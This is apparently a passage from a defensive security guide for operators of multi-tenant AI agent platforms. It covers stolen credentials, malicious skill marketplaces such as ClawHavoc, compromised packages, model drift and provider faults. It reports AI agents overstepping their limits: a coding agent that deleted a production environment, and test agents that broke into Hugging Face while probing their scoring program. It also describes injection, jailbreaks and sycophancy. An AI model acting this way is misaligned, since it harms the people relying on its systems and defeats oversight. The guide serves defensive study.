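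Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected services every week. Just over four and a half days passed between the thief's first login and the export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two. But Salesloft would have needed a copy of the new credential, and an intruder still in Drift's systems could have stolen that too. Regular replacement works better against a thief who has lost access to the source. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes attackers who, in March 2026, used a token they had stolen three weeks earlier, which weekly replacement would have made useless.

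Restricting where a credential works also helps. Cloudflare recommends accepting an outside service's credential only from known network addresses. The thief exported Cloudflare's data from a server at DigitalOcean, a hosting company, so a rule allowing only Drift's own addresses would have blocked the export. But the thief's earlier visits came from an AWS address, and Drift also ran on AWS, so a rule allowing all AWS addresses would have let them through.

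### Taking an inventory

The operator should list every service account and stored token on the platform, and each tenant should list the outside applications its employees have authorised. Reviewing 600 agent accounts at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, so the operator should start with credentials that reach more than one tenant, then review those that can move money or change permissions.

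| Entry | What to record | How the entry can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person, and the team that takes over if they leave | The name belongs to someone who has already left |
| Scope | Every tenant, system and action the credential allows | It omits permissions that the cloud provider granted by default |
| Last use | The date, the calling software and its network address | A recent date may be a thief's |
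| Renewal | How long the credential lasts, what can renew it and where that is stored | It gives the access token's lifetime and ignores the refresh token |
| Revocation test | When someone last tried it, and how long every copy took to stop working | Someone revoked the credential but never tried to use it again |

The reviewer should get the scope from the cloud provider's permission records. A list of accounts the company created would omit Google's managed accounts, which had the broad permissions in both Vertex AI studies. The reviewer should also recheck default roles later because, according to BeyondTrust, customers often add permissions to the ones AWS creates for them.

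To test revocation, the operator can create a harmless test account set up like a real one and copy its access and refresh tokens. It then revokes the account in the normal way and keeps trying both copies from another machine. If the access token still works after 20 minutes, a thief would have had that long too, enough time for about six exports like Cloudflare's. The operator should also look for other ways back in. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user, revoked its secrets and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions, because any of these might have let the thief return.

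The operator can also use the test account to check whether anyone would notice a stolen credential. They can make a call with the account's credential from an unfamiliar address, then ask the people who watch the logs which agent, tenant and user made it. If those people can name only the account, they need better records. If they didn't notice the call, the extra logging may be off, which is the default in AgentCore.

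An orphaned account is one that still works although its agent is gone or nobody is responsible for it. If the example platform retires 60 agents a year and staff forget to close one account in five, it gains 12 orphaned accounts a year. The operator can find them by comparing the account list with the lists of running agents and current employees.

Disabling an orphaned service account is safer than deleting it at once, since a job that runs only at the end of the financial year may still depend on it. The operator can keep the account disabled for a full year and, if someone needs it, restore it with a new credential and a named owner. If an orphaned account becomes active after months without use, it needs an investigation before anyone looks for a new owner.

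## Malicious and compromised tool publishers

A tool publisher can get into the platform without breaking in, because the operator or a tenant installs its tool. The tool then receives whatever agents send it and may be able to copy credentials stored where it runs. A skill influences the agent more directly, because the agent reads its text as instructions.

An installed tool can turn out to be malicious in four ways. Its publisher may have meant harm from the start. An attacker may take over an honest publisher's account. A publisher may win trust with a good tool, then make it malicious or sell it to someone who does. Or an impostor may publish a tool under a name that people mistake for a familiar one.

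| Case | Check most likely to catch it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile from the start | Examine the whole package before admission, and everything it tells people to download | The harmful part appears on an outside website only after the review |
| Honest publisher, stolen account | Compare the release with the publisher's public source code, and wait before installing it | The thief also controls the source code or the release process |
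| Tool changed or sold after winning trust | Compare each update with the approved version, and review the tool again if its owner changes | The tool runs on the publisher's machines, where the operator can't see its code |
| Impostor | Find the tool through a link on the real company's website | The real company has no official tool, so there is nothing to compare |

It isn't always clear whether a publisher is malicious or compromised. PolySwarm, a security company, says that some of the accounts in the campaign described next may not have originally belonged to the attackers. The difference affects the clean-up, because an honest publisher can help work out which releases are safe, but a hostile publisher's other tools must all be removed.

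### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that normally runs on its user's own computer and can open files and run system commands there. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and the start of mass uploads to 31 January. An attacker with a new account had to wait a week, but one with a stolen account could usually have published at once.

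Koi, another security company, named the campaign in *ClawHavoc* (2026). It audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to this one campaign. Most of them posed as ordinary tools, such as video summarisers or cryptocurrency trackers. Their documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. On Windows, this program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. It came in a password-protected archive that automated scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

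The skills themselves contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that none of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged, although 16 engines flagged the Mac program its instructions led to. A reviewer therefore has to follow the instructions to the end on an isolated machine and examine anything that gets downloaded.

The other six skills in Koi's audit used different methods. Two contained a working search tool for a prediction market, with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. Whenever someone ran a search, the backdoor gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which held keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. The remaining three pushed a fake authentication program.

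On a hosted platform, the Windows and Mac programs would mainly endanger the tenants' own computers. The backdoor and the weather tool should worry an operator more, because they could run on the operator's servers without a person installing anything else.

Koi counted 29 skills that imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program, with spellings such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". An automated check for near-matches can catch these, but it would have missed the 17 fake Google Workspace skills because they used the product's correct name. To catch those, the reviewer has to check who published the skill.

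ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and hiding any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. The rule also lets an attacker with three accounts hide an honest competitor's skills. ClawHub later added automated scanning, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills whose publishers had moved the malware to convincing fake websites, where a scan of the package couldn't find it.

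### Why the audits give different totals

Several teams counted the malicious skills within about two weeks, and their totals don't form a single series.

| Audit | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Skills from the account hightower6eu | All malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Every skill on ClawHub | Not given | 341 of 2,857 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills it had analysed so far | 314 | "Hundreds" of 3,016 |
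| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Malicious skills by account | 354 | 386 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's upload history | 677 | 1,184 |
| Koi's update | 16 February | Its findings as ClawHub grew | Not given | 824, with over 10,700 skills on ClawHub |

The OpenSourceMalware row comes from the group's first audit, *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026).

Antiy's total of 1,184 is the largest but is older than Koi's 824, so the totals do not show the campaign growing from 341 to 824 and then to 1,184. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing its total by the 3,498 skills left on the marketplace would give a misleading 34%.

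Koi's two counts are easier to compare. The number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. The 7.7% is approximate because Koi's running total may include skills that ClawHub had taken down.

The totals for each account differ partly because hightower6eu was still uploading. VirusTotal noted on 2 February that its count of 314 was rising. But growth can't explain why OpenSourceMalware attributes 16 skills to an account called jordanprater and Antiy, two days later, attributes only 10. Antiy's second-largest account, with 390 packages, is also missing from OpenSourceMalware's list. The two teams evidently used different records or different rules, and neither explains the gap. Koi gives no figures by account, but its first audit is the best source for a single rate because Koi counted malicious skills and all skills on the same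 marketplace at the same time.

Many of the skills were near-copies of one another. OpenSourceMalware found 28 versions of one "auto-updater" skill from hightower6eu, each with a different random ending to its name. Antiy counted two accounts as the source of 90% of the malicious packages. Banning those two accounts would have removed most of the campaign, but the attackers could easily have replaced them.

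### Installations and victims

These totals don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything through one. OpenSourceMalware recorded almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu's 354 skills, or about 20 each. Antiy recorded about twice as many downloads (14,285) for only 60 skills from another account, moonshine-100rze, or about 240 each.

Download counts are a poor measure too. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) warns that publishers can inflate them. Researchers who audit a whole marketplace may also add to the counts, and a person who downloads a skill may never follow its instructions. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) attributes 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to the campaign. Neither figure appears in the audits by Koi or OpenSourceMalware,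 so an analyst should find out where they came from before using them.

The totals also don't tell an operator whether its own agents use any of these skills.

### What later scans found

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early February and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under new names separately. The true number was probably higher, because they didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%), but that figure includes unreviewed flags, so it isn't the share of skills that were malicious.

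The Snyk team reports that its critical checks each caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills. But the team had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how many the scanner missed. A true false-alarm rate of about 3% could also produce no false alarms in a sample of 100, and at that rate the scanner would wrongly flag about 300 of every 10,000 harmless skills.

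Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and another marketplace in July and August 2026. Their system judged 206 listings malicious and 132 suspicious, 5.4% in total. The researchers excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones, so 5.4% isn't the rate for either marketplace. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools offered as skills, which a company might ban but which aren't disguised malware.

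The team read 140 of the listings rated harmless in full and found no missed threats. A sample that size is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, or 125 of the 5,971 listings in that group. Human review of the flagged listings was unfinished, so the share of correct flags is unknown. Repeat scans gave the same verdict only 84% of the time, so a borderline skill could fail one scan and pass the next.

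In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compare three scanners that look for different things, using 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in the code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether the instructions give an agent too much authority. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but only one scanner flagged 81.9% of those, and all three flagged only 468.

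ClawHub's overall verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, coincidentally the same number as in the Pandey study. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these, SkillSpector flagged 14, and no scanner flagged 50. A language model produced nearly all the verdicts, so they aren't a reliable standard for judging the scanners. Employees of NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation also wrote the comparison, and both organizations have an interest in its results. The finding that the scanners disagree is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on which scanner was right.

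An operator that rejected every skill with at least one flag would refuse 53% of this marketplace. One that rejected only skills with all three flags would refuse under 1% and admit most of the skills with a malicious verdict. Responding to each scanner separately makes more sense. The operator can block a skill with a malware match until someone has examined it, and can review a skill's permissions after a warning about authority.

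### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many skills are malicious in the first place. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented. If $p$ is the malicious share, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.05(1-p)}$$

On 10,000 skills, this gives:

| Malicious share | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Malicious skills missed |
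|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 90 of 585 (15%) | 10 |
| 12% | 1,080 | 440 | 1,080 of 1,520 (71%) | 120 |

The 12% row is close to the share Koi found in February. A vendor that tested this scanner on ClawHub at the time could have reported that 71% of its flags were right. A customer using it on a cleaner collection might find that only 15% were right and think the scanner had got worse. In the ClawHub data from May, only 150 of VirusTotal's 5,225 flags, or about 3%, were on skills with a malicious verdict.

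The operator of the invented platform has a much easier job than a marketplace. With 120 tools and a 1% malicious share, it could expect the scanner to flag about seven tools and could easily investigate them all. It could also review every tool by hand, which would catch some malicious tools the scanner missed.

### LiteLLM's stolen releases

Reviewing a tool at admission doesn't protect the platform if an honest publisher later loses control of it. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software call models from many providers in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that the code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that looked like the company's. The company believes the attack began with Trivy,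 a security scanner it used in its release process.

The first malicious version of LiteLLM went up on PyPI at 10:39 UTC. PyPI quarantined both malicious versions after about 40 minutes, and they were gone by 16:00, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). People who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received a malicious one. So could people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically. The company's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, was safe because it used fixed package versions.

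Suppose each of the 600 agents on the invented platform rebuilt its software once a day at a random time and took the newest LiteLLM. About 17 agents (600 × 40/1,440) would have picked up a malicious version. If they all shared one build, either all 600 or none would have been affected.

The attackers uploaded the files straight to PyPI and didn't change the source code on GitHub. Comparing the PyPI files with the GitHub code would have exposed the additions, and LiteLLM later used this method to confirm that its earlier releases were clean.

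The company then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, but LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October the company's own process built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. The attacker had to get past several independent controls to do this.

### An email tool that changed in an update

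In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, began copying messages to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. Someone had used Postmark's name, released 15 normal versions to build trust, and added the copying in version 1.0.16.

This publisher therefore both impersonated Postmark and changed a trusted tool. Asking Postmark about the package would have revealed a problem at version 1, but testing the early versions would not have, because they worked as described. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have shown a new hidden recipient in the code that sent email. Allowing the tool to contact only Postmark's servers would not have stopped the attack, because it sent the copies through Postmark with the genuine messages.

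### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a release by using a private key to produce a short code that matches the file's exact contents. Anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those contents and that nobody has changed them since. This check detects a file that an attacker has swapped on a download server, or has uploaded using the publisher's stolen password but without its signing key.

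A signature doesn't show that a tool's contents are safe. A hostile publisher can sign its own malware, and an impostor can sign with its own key. If attackers control an honest publisher's release process, their malware can carry that publisher's genuine signature, as happened to LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and in November switched to signing without a stored key. That leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker inside the release process might still be able to get a file signed.

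Signatures are still worth requiring, because they let operators confirm that an update came from the same publisher as the version they approved. As of May 2026, ClawHub had only proposed signatures. A reviewer should also check whether the platform blocks tools with missing or incorrect signatures, because signatures offer no protection if it records a warning and installs the tool anyway.

### Admitting, updating and removing a tool

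Before admitting a tool, the operator should confirm the publisher's identity through the company's own website, examine the complete package, and run it in isolation with fake credentials. The reviewer should record what data the tool needs and which addresses it contacts, for later checks. The reviewer should reject a skill that requires a password-protected download or includes instructions to paste in a command, unless the publisher has a very good reason.

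If a skill fetches its instructions from a website, the publisher can change them without releasing a new version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It checked the site every few hours for new instructions, so whoever ran the site could have redirected as many as 1.5 million users' agents. The operator should refuse skills like this or keep its own fixed copy of the instructions.

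The publisher's own list of permissions is a weak basis for the review. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. In at least one major agent, the list also doesn't limit which tools a skill can use. It only removes the confirmation prompts for the listed ones.

After approval, the operator should pin the tool, which means fixing the exact version that agents install. The operator should also record a fingerprint of the contents, in case someone replaces the file but keeps the version number. The packages that the tool depends on need pinning too. In the Pandey study, 99% of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency left at least one unpinned. An operator can test its pinning by building the same tool on two different days and comparing the fingerprints of everything installed.

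A pinned tool stays the same until the operator updates it, unlike an upstream model, which its provider can change. But pinning can't freeze the code of a tool that runs on its publisher's servers. The operator can save such a tool's descriptions and schemas and block the tool if they change, but the publisher could still change the code without changing either. If the tool handles payments or confidential documents, the operator should ask to host a copy of it.

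When an update arrives, the reviewer should compare it with the approved version and look for new code, instructions, dependencies, outside addresses or owners. If the 120 tools each have two updates a month and each comparison takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 60 hours a month. An operator without that much time should start with tools that can move money, send messages or read credentials.

Waiting a few days before installing updates takes much less work and would have avoided both of LiteLLM's malicious releases in March. It works only if somebody else finds the problem first, and it delays urgent security fixes. The operator therefore needs a way to approve a fix early, but only after a full comparison, since an attacker can also call a malicious update urgent.

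Limited permissions reduce the damage from anything the review misses. Tools need the same isolation as tenants' code, with few credentials and a short list of permitted network addresses. With these limits, ClawHub's fake weather tool could not have read the configuration file or sent it out. For a tool that sends email, the operator should also send a test message and check the mail service's record of recipients. This check would have revealed the extra copy that postmark-mcp sent.

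The last step is revocation, which takes more than removing the tool from the registry. Agents may already have copies, and a package cache may reinstall the tool at the next rebuild. The operator has to find every agent that uses the affected version, stop those copies, clear the caches and tell the tenants. It should also replace every credential the tool could have read. LiteLLM advised affected users to treat all their credentials as compromised, even though the packages had been available for only 40 minutes.

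If the publisher is honest but compromised, the operator can return to the last approved version of the tool while waiting for a clean release. If the publisher is hostile, the operator should remove all of the publisher's tools and look for other accounts that use the same code or download addresses. OpenSourceMalware linked two ClawHub publishers because one publisher's skills downloaded files from the other's GitHub account.

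A reviewer can test revocation by having the operator install a harmless dummy tool in several test workspaces, revoke it while one agent is in the middle of a task, and measure how long the last copy keeps working. To test the update check, someone can submit an update that makes the dummy tool contact a new address. If the update is approved, the update reviewers probably missed the change and would probably have missed the one in postmark-mcp.

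## Changes in the upstream model

An operator can keep an approved copy of a tool and compare each update with it, but usually can't do this with the upstream model because the model runs on the provider's servers. A change to the model can affect all 600 agents on the invented platform at once, and the operator may notice only that some of them have started making odd mistakes.

Many providers let customers pin a model by asking for one exact version. Pinning helps with only some kinds of change.

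| Change | Warning | What may break on the platform | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced upgrade | Often weeks or months | Tool-call format, refusals, resistance to injection, respect for a task's limits | Yes, until the old version retires |
| Silent change or fault in the servers | None | Tool calls with wrong or garbled arguments | No, because the pinned version runs on the same servers |
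| Substitution by a cheaper model | None | Harder tasks, and possibly resistance to injection | No, because the seller ignores the request |
| Retirement or withdrawal of access | Whatever the contract requires | Every call fails, and a hurried replacement may behave differently | No |
| Deliberate tampering | None | Whatever the attacker chose | Only if the attacker left the pinned version alone |

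### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

By the middle of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to a set of coding problems ran and passed their tests without editing, but in June only 10% did. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%.

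Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study measured changed behaviour rather than lost ability. The study's first version asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite".

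Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and this fuller test produced the fall from 84% to 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains why the two teams disagree about the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30, so a few easy divisions would have identified most of them. An operator can make a similar mistake if it tests the agent only on invoices that the agent should pay.

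James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

A change in a model's behaviour can damage an agent platform as much as a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version. The model had improved at these problems, but software that ran its answers directly would have mostly stopped working.

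The study also tested an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March example, the model found the right answer but wrote it in a format the agent's software couldn't read, so the user would have received an error message. A later model could also introduce this fault.

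An operator can make its software tolerate small changes in the model's output format, but too much tolerance is dangerous. A program that searches the whole reply for anything resembling a tool call might run one that the model was only quoting from a supplier's email.

*ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt at continuous monitoring, in which researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts these researchers found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Small shifts on public benchmarks don't show that a platform's own tool calls still work.

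### Whether safety behaviour survives an upgrade

Chen and colleagues also sent the models 100 questions that they should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June without the jailbreak, and 100 in March and 96 in June with it. The GPT-3.5 differences are small enough to be due to chance, but its update clearly didn't bring the improvement that GPT-4's did.

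GPT-4 also became less likely to answer harmless questions. It answered 97.6% of questions from public opinion polls in March and 22.1% in June. On an agent platform, a similar change could stop an agent from summarising a staff survey, and the agent's owner might then move the work to a model that refuses fewer requests.

These models are old, and a jailbreak typed by a user isn't the same as an instruction hidden in a document. The hotel-system trials by Baig and colleagues are more recent evidence on injection. Their results varied widely between models, so an operator can't assume that an injection test result from one model applies to another. The trials don't isolate the effect of an upgrade, because the models differed in more than their version numbers.

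A provider's own tests may miss a behavioural change even when its staff suspect one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model much too eager to please. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

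OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

If the accounts clerk tells an agent that a mismatched invoice is fine, an agent running on a sycophantic model may agree with her and schedule the payment at her employer's expense. A general test of invoice reading would miss this, because the model can still detect the mismatch. The operator needs test cases in which the user is confidently wrong.

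The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. If the hypothetical platform ran a similarly changed model for four days, its agents would make about 120,000 tool calls in that time.

### Faults in the provider's servers

A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. In one, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs on 5 August. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

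The invented platform averages 1,250 tool calls an hour. If each came from one Sonnet 4 request, the fault would have affected about 10 calls an hour at first and 200 in the worst hour.

The affected calls would also have clustered. Anthropic says that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, all three model calls in the clerk's invoice task would be misrouted about once in two million tasks. If every follow-up went to the same server as the first call, it would happen about once in 125 tasks. Some tenants could therefore have many misrouted calls in a week while others saw nothing unusual. A monitoring program that kept one connection open might also stay on a good server, so it should start a new session for each test.

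The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third fault, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could remove the most likely next word from consideration. A stray character can do more harm in a tool call than in a report, because it could make the call fail or refer to the wrong record.

Misrouting rates differed between services for customers using the same model name. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An operator should therefore test the model through the same service that its agents use.

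Anthropic says its tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that sends a bad tool call may notice the error and try again, so a test that checks only the finished task will record a success. But if the first call paid the wrong account, retrying won't recover the money. Tests for an agent platform should score each tool call as well as the final result.

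Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the faults didn't look like a single problem. On 9 September, software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic said the misrouting had begun on 5 August, five weeks earlier, and had affected a small percentage of requests. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, recorded the problem as resolved on 17 September and linked to the full explanation. An operator that relied on the provider's notices would have spent most of that time looking for the fault in its own software.

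Repairs need testing too. Anthropic warned that its fix to the word-selection software could slightly change which words the model considered, and that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

### Checking that the provider serves the model it names

A company that sells access to a model could send some requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices as $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. If the platform's 30,000 daily calls each produced 500 output tokens, a dishonest reseller could charge $150 a day for Sol's output and pay $7.50 for Luna's. An operator could cheat its tenants in the same way.

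Asking the model for its name proves little, because a hidden instruction can tell it what to answer. A better audit is to send the same prompts many times to both the suspected service and a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the auditor can run the trusted copy on its own machines. Otherwise, it has to buy access directly from the developer and treat that as the trusted copy.

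The audit also has to allow for randomness. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice and found that 2.8% of the March version's answers changed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% changed. An auditor who treated any difference above 5% as proof of substitution would have wrongly concluded that the June version had been replaced between its two runs.

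A real difference still doesn't prove dishonesty, because the services may use different settings or one may have a fault like Anthropic's. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't rule out the accusation, but they noted that the study people were citing gave no evidence for it. Anthropic also says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers have little way to check these claims from outside, so the contract should name the exact model version and require the provider to disclose any compression or rerouting.

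A dishonest seller may also recognise audit requests and send only those to the genuine model. The auditor should make its prompts look like ordinary work and send them at irregular times through a normal customer account.

### Deliberate tampering

An employee or intruder at the provider could alter a model's training data, its weights or the software that serves it. They might want to change only one decision. For example, an altered model could approve invoices from a particular supplier without checking the contract, but handle all other invoices correctly.

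Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. A test set of 10,000 invoices would reveal the change only if one of them named that supplier, and the operator has no way to guess the name. An operator that runs a published model on its own machines can compare the file's fingerprint with the developer's. As with a signed tool, this detects changes made to the file after release, but not a model that was already altered when the developer released it.

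The payment system can still limit the damage by independently checking the account number against the tenant's approved suppliers. The altered model then can't pay a new account on its own. The operator doesn't need to know whether the wrong payment came from tampering, injection or an ordinary mistake for this check to work.

### When a provider ends access

Model retirement is the most predictable change, but its effects can be the most sudden. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026. From then on, requests for these models return an error, because OpenAI doesn't redirect them to a replacement. If all 600 agents used GPT-5, they would stop working at the same time.

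The replacements also accept different settings. GPT-5 had a reasoning setting called "minimal" that the newer models lack. GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface, so an agent could pass a test of its written answers and then fail at its first tool call. Terra, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, costs four times as much for input. An operator might reasonably choose a cheaper model, but should test its resistance to injection before using it.

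A provider can also withdraw access because of a dispute. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a widely used coding tool. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and refused to supply future models in the meantime.

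OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, less than half of what it gave GPT-5's users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

The cut-off never took effect. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and gave more developers access to Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

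An operator in Cursor's position should have a tested alternative model ready, but shouldn't move everyone to it on the day the notice arrives. The alternative needs its own injection tests, because after a hurried switch, agents could follow injected instructions that the old model would have ignored.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API keys. A shared platform could offer its tenants the same option, but it would then have 40 more keys to protect, and each tenant would need its own agreement on what the provider may keep.

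### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody has attacked it and the model hasn't changed. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers use, and caused a 13-hour outage.

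Bollinger and colleagues call this pattern "institutional compromise". An organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent pursues its task beyond the limits its owners intended. Existing systems can do this. The researchers also warn that people review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so its effective authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it.

In interviews, experts recommended watching for agents that do far more than a task requires. On the hypothetical platform, an agent asked to correct one supplier's address might update 200 records. A limit on how many records the agent can change without approval would stop this, whatever the cause.

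In a much larger case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

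Unlike drift, the intrusion didn't depend on a change in the model. An agent may have the same tendency on its first day and its hundredth, so comparing the two days wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI needed better barriers around the agents and a quicker way to notice what they were doing. The agents were working on a hacking task, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an accounts agent would break into another system. It better supports the view that an operator shouldn't assume its agents are isolated until someone has tested whether they can reach one another.

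### How many probes the operator needs

A fixed probe is a test task that the operator repeats unchanged to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. A set of probes should cover tool-call format, ordinary requests that the agent should not refuse, injected instructions, and tasks with a clear limit. The probes should run against dummy tools, so that a wrong payment moves no real money. Where possible, a simple program should score the tool calls, because if another AI model scores them, a change in that model can look like a change in the one under test.

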